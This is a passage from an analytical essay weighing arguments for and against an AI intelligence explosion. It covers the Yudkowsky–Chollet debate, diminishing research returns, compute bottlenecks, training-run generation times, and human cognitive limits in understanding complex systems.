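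Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the organisation he co-founded.)

Chollet begins by denying that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that "all possible problems" includes worlds with no patterns. The real world has many patterns, and some methods can learn far more of them than others.

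His example is predicting the tosses of a coin that may be biased. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance works perfectly for one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula in probability, learns from experience. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails this is 151/227, or about two-thirds. After a couple of hundred tosses, Laplace's rule does nearly as well as the fixed rule on the 73 percent coin, and it also works for coins with any other bias. A person is more general still. If the tosses go heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, a person soon notices the cycle, but Laplace's rule only converges on a one-third chance of heads for each toss. No method is perfectly general, but one can be much more general than another.

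Chollet's claim about environments is stronger than his use of the theorem. He says that children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human intelligence, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. A new AI would likewise need the right experience, however good its design.

Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs some experience but sees no reason it should need decades. People learned Go over many centuries by studying under masters and collecting records of games. AlphaGo Zero started without those records, played against itself for three days, and became far better than any human.

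This shows that experience needn't be slow to acquire, but Go is an unusually favourable case. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, play it millions of times, and always tell who won. An AI learning to train better AIs has nothing as quick and accurate to practise on.

Chollet also argues that if the quality of a brain determined what its owner could achieve, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and gain extraordinary power, but mostly they don't. Yudkowsky replies that even von Neumann had a brain of ordinary size and speed. All humans share nearly the same design, so the differences between them give little information about a mind that is a hundred times larger or a million times faster. He adds that studying the smartest chimpanzee would have been a poor way to predict whether humans could reach the Moon.

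That is a good reply to anyone who claims to have found an upper limit. It is less useful for estimating how much an AI would gain from being somewhat smarter than its makers, a stage that gradual self-improvement would go through first.

Chollet argues that building an AI takes a whole civilisation, not an individual mind. Yudkowsky answers that single systems have already beaten the combined efforts of humanity at chess and Go. He adds that people combine their abilities badly. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online with help from strong players. One game is weak evidence about scientific research, where work is easier to divide, but it suggests that a thousand people together are less than a thousand times as capable as one.

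### Science as a self-improving system

The other half of Chollet's argument is historical. Civilisation has been improving itself for a long time, because science produces better tools and the tools help to produce more science. If such feedback led to explosive growth, scientific progress should have exploded already. But he thinks it has been roughly linear, with physics advancing about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. He had already argued in a 2012 essay, *The Singularity Is Not Coming*, that progress was linear even though the resources going into science grew exponentially.

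If true, that would be a very pessimistic finding. In the basic model, exponentially growing effort produces exponentially growing results for any fixed r above zero, even 0.1. For the results to be only linear, r would have to keep falling towards zero. AI software that behaved this way would fall far short of an intelligence explosion.

But "about as much progress" is a judgement about how important discoveries were, and importance has no natural unit. The same problem came up with chess engines, because their progress is linear when measured in Elo and exponential when measured in equivalent computing time. Computers in 2000 could do far more than computers in 1950, but a historian might reasonably regard the invention of the transistor as more important than any later improvement to it. A ranking of great discoveries also doesn't show how much further research they made possible.

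Yudkowsky correctly answers that world economic output has grown exponentially, which refutes Chollet's claim that complex systems never do so in practice. But this gives his case only limited support. The world's population and stock of machinery have also grown, so economic growth isn't due to better ideas alone, and steady exponential growth isn't an explosion. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames bureaucracy and expects a single unified AI to do better. He gives little evidence for that, and a company running a million copies of an AI might also need some bureaucracy.

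Chollet argues that fixing one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real and that any kind of problem-solving can be sped up, but he doesn't expect an explosion, because no system exists in isolation.

Yudkowsky partly accepts this. He imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast but still have to use ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might become only 50 times as fast. At that rate, a year's progress would still take only about a week. Both numbers are made up, but the example shows that the two men disagree more about how much bottlenecks matter than about whether they exist.

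### Growth that has to last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion needs very fast growth to continue through an enormous increase in intelligence, and that its defenders haven't given good reasons to expect this. He doesn't claim to have found a barrier to such growth. The defenders usually have in mind machines hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as a person. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years, so most of them assume that growth speeds up. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

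Thorstad warns that accelerating trends often end. In 1960, when the world's population had been growing faster and faster, a model implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over eight billion, and its growth has been slowing for decades.

Thorstad's main reason to expect the same of AI is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The careless fish near the surface are caught first, and those left are deeper and warier. This happens no matter who is fishing, so ideas would also get harder to find if AI systems did the research. Even a modest fall in research productivity, he says, becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

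The fall does compound, but so does the growth of the workforce. After ten doublings of AI software, roughly the thousandfold increase that Thorstad discusses, the workforce is 1,024 times its original size. The table compares the eleventh doubling with the first.

| r | Work needed for the eleventh doubling, relative to the first | Time needed, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 323 times | 0.32 times |
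| 1 | 1,024 times | the same |
| 0.7 | about 20,000 times | about 20 times |

At r = 1.2, research has become more than 300 times as hard, but progress is three times as fast as at the start. Thorstad himself notes that some models that produce explosions already include falling research productivity. His evidence that productivity falls is good, but it isn't enough on its own to rule out an explosion.

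He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than inputs such as transistor counts and computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains on the usual measures. As with science, these may be the wrong measures for this purpose. But Thorstad is right that anyone who talks about a thousandfold increase in intelligence should say what has increased. If they mean the amount of research the system can do, they also have to show that better software increases it in proportion.

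Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is more damaging. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. The comparison also mixes up intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems, since plenty of people more intelligent than Turing didn't invent anything comparable. In a passage that *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes, the AI researcher Toby Walsh similarly distinguishes being intelligent enough to do a task from being able to improve one's intelligence at it.

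The same criticism applies to better evidence than Chalmers had, because an estimate of r from recent AI research describes only the range that human researchers have already covered. A thousandfold increase from accelerating growth requires r to stay above 1 for most of another ten doublings, and nobody has data from that range. This is the strongest part of Thorstad's case. It justifies doubt about how far an explosion would go, but it isn't evidence that r is below 1 now. He calls the singularity hypothesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. That seems fair for a prediction of infinite intelligence in 18 months, but an r slightly above 1 is no more extraordinary than one slightly below it.

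Even a short-lived speed-up in AI progress could matter. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that faster progress could leave safety research and society's ability to respond further behind.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy predicts that a self-improving AI will progress quickly at first, while it finds the "low-hanging fruit", then slow down as useful changes become rarer and smaller. One difficulty is that a general-purpose mind has many abilities, and a change that improves one may make another worse. It's much harder to check that a mind has become better overall than to check that a sorting program has become faster.

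On the other hand, a mind with many parts offers many places to look for improvements, and the gains can multiply. If an AI could improve its training method, training data, architecture and use of hardware by a factor of five each, and no further, it would still end up 625 times as efficient.

Yampolskiy describes the valuable changes as forming a bell curve over time. Added together, they would produce an S-curve, with the system improving faster and faster until the bell curve's peak and more and more slowly after it. This forecast is compatible with an intelligence explosion that runs for a while and then stops. The result would look like Naam's model if the peak came soon after AI took over the research, but much more like what Good predicted if it came ten doublings later.

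## The case that experiments, computing power and time set the pace

Progress could slow even if thinking became abundant and minds were fairly easy to redesign. Researchers would still have to test their ideas, and a fixed stock of computers can run only a limited number of experiments, however fast the supply of AI labour grows.

The basic model leaves out this problem because it counts only labour, and some more elaborate models leave it out too. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes the computing power that runs automated researchers but defers the computing power for their experiments to future work.

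### Inputs that cannot replace each other

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the inputs are complements and the scarcer one limits output.

Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, each as a multiple of its starting value. If the two have equal weight, the standard formula for research effort E is

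E = (½K^p + ½L^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 0.5, p is −1 and the formula simplifies to

E = 2KL ÷ (K + L)

Labour and computing power both start at 1, so research effort also starts at 1. If computing power stays at 1 and labour doubles, effort rises to 1.33. Ten times the labour raises it to 1.82, and a hundred times raises it to 1.98. Even unlimited labour would only double research effort.

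The table gives the research effort for other values of σ, with computing power still fixed at 1.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.9 it would be 512, so if the inputs were only mild complements, a long acceleration would be possible before the shortage of computers stopped it.

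Once effort hits a ceiling, software still improves, but the improvements no longer increase the effort going into research. At r = 1.2, each doubling then takes 78 percent more time than the last, whereas in the basic model it takes 11 percent less.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu work out what an explosion requires in each case. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, that r must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, effort rises only with the square root of labour, so r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get *easier* to find as the software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without any help from AI.

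### What the companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four AI companies divided their research budgets between people and computers. Their 27 yearly observations run to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek.

The method relies on prices. Computation has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If computers can easily do researchers' work, a company trying to keep its costs down should respond by buying much more computation per employee. In the formula, σ is the percentage by which computation per employee rises when pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of computation.

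On this basis, they estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, at 2.58. At that value, the two would be good substitutes, and a shortage of computers wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

But raw computing power may be the wrong input to measure. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best current ones, each experiment needs more computation as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, replacing computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. This time σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

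The answer changes because the prices of the two inputs moved in opposite directions relative to pay. In both versions, labour's share of the research budget fell. A unit of computation was getting cheaper relative to pay, so companies seem to have been replacing people with computation. The price of a frontier-sized experiment, however, was rising faster than pay, because the models grew so quickly. Companies still put a larger share of their money into experiments, which suggests that they had no good substitute.

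The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments is constant, even though the second version is about that number. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate "badly wrong".

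The first estimate isn't very secure either. It stays above 1 in most of their checks, but falls to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. (With equal weights, the ceiling on effort would still be over 300 times the starting level.)

All of the data also come from companies that employed human researchers. They contain nothing like a sudden thousandfold increase in labour, so even a good estimate of σ for those years might not apply to an AI workforce.

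### Learning from smaller experiments

One reply is that researchers don't need to run every experiment at full size. If a company can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth as large, it can run a thousand of them with the computing power that one full-size experiment would use.

That would speed up research, but it wouldn't by itself remove the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu point out that such a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because it multiplies the number of useful experiments only once. More efficient software doesn't help either in their second version, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for frontier models by the same proportion. To keep the feedback going, AI systems would have to get steadily better at predicting large-scale results from small-scale ones.

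In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think this is plausible. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further research might improve the methods. But experiments that use little computation may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, so Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed.

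Smarter researchers could also choose their experiments better, which could help a great deal but has a limit too. If one experiment in 20 currently leads to an improvement, choosing perfectly would produce 20 times as many improvements with the same computing power. Further gains would require larger improvements from each successful experiment, or improvements that needed no experiment.

How well small experiments work depends partly on whether good ideas are equally valuable at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some of the most important ones were not. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find the sources of that gain.

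They first took a small transformer, removed its modern features one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most features made less than a twofold difference. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, made the small model only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some improvements overlapped. This weakens the hope that a self-improving AI could multiply modest gains from many parts of its design.

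Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. To reach a fairly easy accuracy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. For a harder target it needed 29 times as much, and the gap kept widening. Extrapolating to the amount of computation developers used in 2023, they estimated that switching to early transformers cut the computation needed by a factor of 352.

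Developers also adopted a better rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more training text. This second change, which also helped more at large scale, multiplied efficiency by another 3.7. With the smaller improvements included, efficiency rose by a factor of about 3,360, or nearly 12 doublings. About 10 of those doublings came from the two changes that depended on scale.

These numbers are rough. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the factor of 352 depends on extending a trend far beyond the sizes in the experiments. The work also stops in 2023 and leaves out both better selection of training data and the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models.

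If the general pattern is right, though, much of what looks like steady software progress came from using existing ideas on ever larger computers. Suppose developers add a feature that always doubles a transformer's efficiency, and train larger models every year. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they stay just twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

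With a fixed stock of computers, that source of progress would disappear. Chan and colleagues accept that estimates of r from the period of rapid hardware growth could therefore be too high for a software intelligence explosion. A new design as good as the transformer would still bring a large gain, because the fixed stock of computers would already be enormous, but its advantage wouldn't keep growing.

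Gundlach and colleagues add that limited computing power would make such designs harder to discover, because they may look unimpressive in small tests. Their own experiments are partly evidence against this. By comparing very small models of several sizes, they could see the transformer pulling ahead, although they already knew which design had won.

The rule for dividing computation between model size and training text is a less encouraging example. Kaplan and colleagues derived an early version in 2020 and recommended too little text, partly because they had extrapolated from small models. Hoffmann and colleagues published the better rule in 2022. Extrapolating from small experiments can work, but it can also fail on a question where the right answer improves efficiency several-fold.

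### Work that has to happen in order

More computers would let researchers run more experiments at once, but each experiment would still take time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times.

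The equation that allows for duplicated work doesn't capture this. It reduces the benefit of extra researchers, but enough researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell instead sets a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once, and this limit rises as tools for dividing and coordinating the work improve.

If the limit rises as fast as the research workforce, the usual conclusions hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only enough to sustain exponential growth, automation might speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when the extra agents stop helping.

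In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord examines how long it takes to get from a better AI to its better successor, which he calls the generation time. The basic model treats feedback as continuous, so any improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, someone has to build and train the improved system before it can contribute.

Ord illustrates the importance of generation time with a toy model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI systems that do research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings takes four years, so computer speed would grow without limit as year four approached.

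Now suppose each turn of the loop always takes at least three months. Only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too. This is true however large the gains are. Ord turns this into a general condition. If the nth turn takes time Tₙ and adds ΔAₙ to the AI's ability, there is a vertical asymptote exactly when

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

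The first sum is finite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. For example, shrinking as 1/n is too slow, but shrinking as 1/n^1.01 is fast enough. The second condition is much easier to meet, since even adding the same amount each generation satisfies it.

Growth can be very fast even without a vertical asymptote. In the basic model at r = 2, the first doubling takes 12 months and the series of doublings ends after 41. Suppose, for example, that each generation of AIs also has to work for three months before its improvements take effect.

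| Months | Software level with continuous feedback | Software level with three-month generations |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 24 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| 36 | 68 | 20 |
| 48 | series has ended | 776 |
| 54 | series has ended | about 370,000 |

In this example, waiting three months for each generation removes the asymptote, but growth is still faster than exponential. The software improves 39-fold between months 36 and 48, and nearly 500-fold in the six months after that. It reaches 1,024 times its starting level by month 51 instead of month 40, a delay of less than a year.

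Ord shows that growth is normally faster than exponential, but without an asymptote, when gains grow more than proportionally with ability and the generation time can't fall to zero. In continuous models, such growth occurs only in a narrow range of cases, and in the basic model it doesn't occur at all.

The example rests on two generous assumptions, however: that r stays at 2, and that a single generation can eventually improve the software many times over. Ord finds it more plausible that each generation would improve the AI by a roughly fixed proportion. If each generation takes a year and adds 50 percent, ability grows by 50 percent a year. Cutting the generation time to three months would multiply ability by about five each year. Growth accelerates while the generation time is falling, then becomes steadily exponential at a higher rate, and finally flattens as the AI approaches some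 other limit.

Training runs are the most obvious obstacle to shorter generations. A run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Epoch AI found that runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because longer ones wouldn't be worth the wait.

But companies choose long runs because they want more capable models. If a better method cut the required computation by a factor of ten, a company could train the same model in nine days instead of three months. It would probably prefer to train a better model for the full three months, though it might choose differently if AI systems were doing valuable research.

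Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. They can train it further in particular skills, or improve the software that gives it tools and instructions, which may take only seconds to change. Ord doubts that these short improvement loops could produce very large gains while the underlying model stays the same. Each loop probably has a minimum duration too, and the quickest ones improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

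He also warns that slower forms of growth aren't necessarily safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed never increased again, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

### Losses in the loop

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert combines several of these obstacles in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He says recursive self-improvement, as people usually imagine it, requires a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, each model brings bigger gains than the last, and the process keeps running without losing efficiency.

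Lambert expects AI models to become central to AI development and predicts a year or more of rapid progress. But he thinks friction will undermine all three requirements. As companies put more computers and AI agents to work on a problem, he expects more of the effort to go into repetition. He calls the result "lossy self-improvement" and thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

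One source of friction is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. AI agents are already useful for lowering a single measure, such as a model's prediction error. But a model that scores better isn't always more useful, and the best human researchers are good at making many ideas work together. Lambert says more than 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities.

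This description of the work is believable, but Lambert's forecast depends on the size of the losses, which he doesn't measure. In the basic model, progress is linear if research effort stops growing and r is 1. Losing a constant share of the AI labour, such as half, would slow every doubling without changing r. Friction therefore prevents an explosion only if the wasted share grows quickly enough as the workforce expands.

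Other AI researchers mention similar obstacles. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. The sample wasn't random, only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the number of mentions doesn't show how strong a constraint is.

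Data could matter less for AI research than for most other work. Chan and colleagues note that internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. But AI research offers some of the quick feedback that lets models learn mathematics from their own attempts, while biology often depends on slow physical experiments.

Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could easily produce many ideas, but that separating the good from the bad would be hard. One participant said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart.

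If that is right, judgement can partly replace computing power, because a researcher who recognises bad ideas doesn't have to test them. An AI with far better judgement than any human could get much more out of the same computers. But it might first have to learn that judgement from a great many experiments.

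## How limited minds handle systems more complex than themselves

Good judgement about which changes are worth testing usually comes from understanding the system. An AI working on its successor would have to understand something at least as complicated as itself, or find ways to improve it without understanding it. According to an old saying, if the human brain were simple enough for people to understand, people would be too simple to understand it. The saying implies that no mind can understand something at least as complicated as itself.

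O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the saying to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who remembered his father, Emerson M. Pugh, using it around 1938. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* lists the father as a physicist. If the saying is true, it should apply to an AI as much as to a person. A more intelligent mind would also be more complicated, so it would be no closer to understanding itself. The complexity brake relies on much the same intuition.

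Pugh was right if understanding a brain means knowing every detail of it at once. Memories are part of the brain, so nobody could store a full record of their own brain's connections alongside everything else they know, unless the record were much shorter than what it described. But few people who want to understand the brain are seeking that level of detail. In a passage reproduced in Rutgers' *Lecture 6 Quotes*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter distinguishes understanding one brain "in every last detail" from understanding how brains work in general, as a mechanic understands car engines, and he sees no obstacle to the general kind.

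Hofstadter later wrote that human nature prevents people from "fully understanding" that nature (quoted in Intertwingled's *I am not a strange loop*). The reviewer in Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness* left out "fully" and so criticised a much stronger claim.

Someone who wants to build a better engine needs to know how engines work and a lot about the part they are changing, but they don't need to picture every molecule in the engine. The saying also imagines one brain trying to understand itself, whereas brain science is the work of many thousands of people with libraries and computers. The saying is therefore a poor argument that minds can't understand minds. It does raise the more useful question of how people understand anything complicated when each of them can think about so little at once.

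### How much a person can hold in mind

Working memory is the small store that holds information while someone is using it. In 1956 George Miller suggested, as a rough estimate, that people can remember about seven "chunks" in short-term memory tasks. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed many kinds of experiment and concluded that the limit is three to five chunks. *The Magical Mystery Four* gives the same range for young adults, and distinguishes this central store from the ability to repeat a list, which varies with the task.

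A chunk can contain a lot. Most people can't repeat 1066149217891945 after hearing it once, but it's easy for anyone who notices that it consists of four famous years. The limit is on the number of chunks, and learning can make each chunk bigger.

Remembering four things is easier than working out how they affect one another. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* with 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced with the type of data used. Each problem showed a bar chart of made-up results on an everyday topic, and participants had to choose the wording that described it correctly.

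Suppose a chart shows that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. This is a two-way interaction, because the effect of freshness depends on the flavour. If this difference in preference between the flavours is also larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, three variables interact, and anyone who ignores one of them will describe the pattern wrongly.

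Problems with more variables also take more reading, which could by itself make them harder. The researchers therefore compared one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that used the same total number of bars. Participants were slower and less accurate with four interacting variables than with three, and they did no better than chance with five.

This small experiment used one kind of problem and deliberately prevented people from splitting the problem into easier pieces. It therefore measured what people can grasp at once, which is much less than they can eventually work out. A statistician with a computer, for example, can analyse a five-way interaction in an afternoon.

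Graeme Halford, who led the study, warned that workers overloaded by a problem that exceeds the limit may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision, especially under time pressure or in unusual combinations of circumstances (University of Queensland, 2005). Simplifying is also how people cope successfully with complicated systems, so the result depends largely on whether the things they leave out matter.

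### A chip that neuroscience could not explain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a system people already understood, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this 3,510-transistor chip, and the Atari Video Game System used a nearly identical version. Other researchers had already photographed the chip, mapped all its wiring, and built a simulator accurate enough to run the original games.

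This gave Jonas and Kording far better data than any neuroscientist has. They had the complete wiring diagram and the state of every transistor at every moment, and they could remove any transistor. They used the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as the chip's "behaviours".

An earlier analysis of part of the wiring grouped transistors by their connections, much as neuroscientists look for cell types. It found real patterns, such as a group of transistors that store information. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the patterns fell far short of explaining how the chip computes.

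Jonas and Kording then removed transistors one at a time to see whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing one of the rest sometimes stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and one game happened to depend on them in a way that the others didn't. A careless researcher might have concluded that some of them were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

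The result reflects badly on the methods, but it doesn't show that the chip is beyond human understanding, since undergraduates learn how such processors work. They learn in terms of registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which combines them, and can ignore individual transistors most of the time. The analyses used all the data but didn't include these concepts.

Jonas and Kording also limited their study by using only games. They point out that simple, specially written programs might have separated the chip's functions, but that neuroscientists can't yet do anything similar with a brain. In their summary, they say the methods fall short "when used naïvely". AI researchers are in a better position, because they can give a network any input they choose and change any part of it.

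But engineers had designed the 6502 in modules, so a neat explanation existed. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether the brain has a similar structure.

### Why modules help

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon explained the value of modules with a story about two watchmakers. Hora and Tempus both make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and then joins ten larger groups into a watch. If the phone rings, he loses only the group he is working on.

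Let p be the chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. The average number of steps needed to complete a group of n parts, counting all the failed attempts, is

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) ÷ (p × (1 − p)ⁿ)

At p = 1 percent, Tempus has only a 0.004 percent chance of finishing each watch he starts, and he needs about 2.3 million steps per completed watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps per group. He has 111 groups to complete (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), so he needs about 1,174 steps. He is therefore about 2,000 times as fast. (Simon's own estimate was 4,000, because he assumed that Hora's attempts last about five steps on average, although most of them run to the full ten.)

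| Chance of interruption per part | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora | Hora's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 times |
| 1% | 2.3 million | 1,174 | about 2,000 times |
| 2% | 30 billion | 1,243 | about 24 million times |

Modules hardly matter when interruptions are rare, but they matter more as the watch gets bigger. If the number of parts doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, with a 1 percent chance of interruption, Hora's work roughly doubles, while Tempus's increases about 23,000-fold. If doubling the number of parts in a mind doubled its ability, Hora's method would correspond to r = 1 in the basic model, which is enough for steady exponential growth. With Tempus's method, progress would soon nearly stop.

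The story is about assembling a watch, though, and Hora already had a design that could be split into stable groups. Finding such a design may be the hard part. Simon used the story to argue that complex things evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, and that this is why so much of nature consists of parts within parts. He didn't take the numbers literally.

Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within modules and only weakly between them. His example is a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out within hours, but the whole building takes days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperatures.

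Near-decomposability greatly reduces what a designer has to think about. A watch with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts that could affect each other. Hora's groups reduce this to 4,995 pairs, each within a group of ten. A group of ten still exceeds the limit of four, but a watchmaker doesn't have to consider all ten parts at once.

Repeated structure in a system makes its description shorter, which weakens the argument that a mind has no room to store a description of itself. Simon describes a grid of 64 letters with only 35 symbols by naming the blocks that repeat. A brain or an AI that reuses the same kinds of circuit many times could also have a description much shorter than itself.

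Simon saw that this might make people too optimistic. They may be able to understand the world because most of it is nearly decomposable, or it may only look that way because they fail to notice the parts that aren't. He thought the first explanation was at least half the truth. But very few imaginable systems are nearly decomposable, and if a better mind is not one of them, human experience with watches and chips would be a poor guide to how hard that mind is to design.

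### What the workarounds cost

Abstraction lets people name a module and then forget about its insides, but it fails when the insides matter. Fast processors, for example, guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. Chips had done this for about two decades by 2018, but nearly everyone who wrote software for them ignored it and assumed that instructions simply ran in order. In January of that year, researchers made public an attack called Spectre, which could steal passwords and other secrets by exploiting the traces that wrong guesses leave behind.

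Some complexity remains however cleverly people divide the work. Fred Brooks, who had managed development of a large operating system at IBM, made this point in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. He distinguished the "accidental" difficulties of programming, such as awkward languages and slow machines, from the "essential" ones, which come from the problem itself. For example, tax software has to include every exception in the tax code, whatever language its programmers use.

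If accidental difficulties take up half of a project's time, eliminating all of them only doubles the speed. A tenfold improvement is possible only if they take up at least nine-tenths. Brooks thought they took up less than that by 1986, and predicted that no single development would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

This limit applies to tools that help a human thinker. An AI that can do the thinking isn't bound by it in the same way, because it can also work on the essential part. But the essential part remains, and if it grows quickly as minds get better, the AI will have to deal with all of it.

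Writing things down and sharing them among colleagues helps with the limits of any one memory, but it takes time. A group of ten people contains 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a group of 100 contains 4,950. Brooks's earlier book, *The Mythical Man-Month*, warns that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because the newcomers have to learn the project from people who are already busy. Good modules reduce the need for communication because most people then need to talk only to their own group.

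As a field grows, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the "burden of knowledge" in a 2009 paper. Inventors can respond by studying for longer, specialising more narrowly, or both. Specialists then have to work in larger teams to cover the same range of knowledge. In data on American inventors, Jones found that people were making their first inventions later in life, changing fields less often and working in bigger teams.

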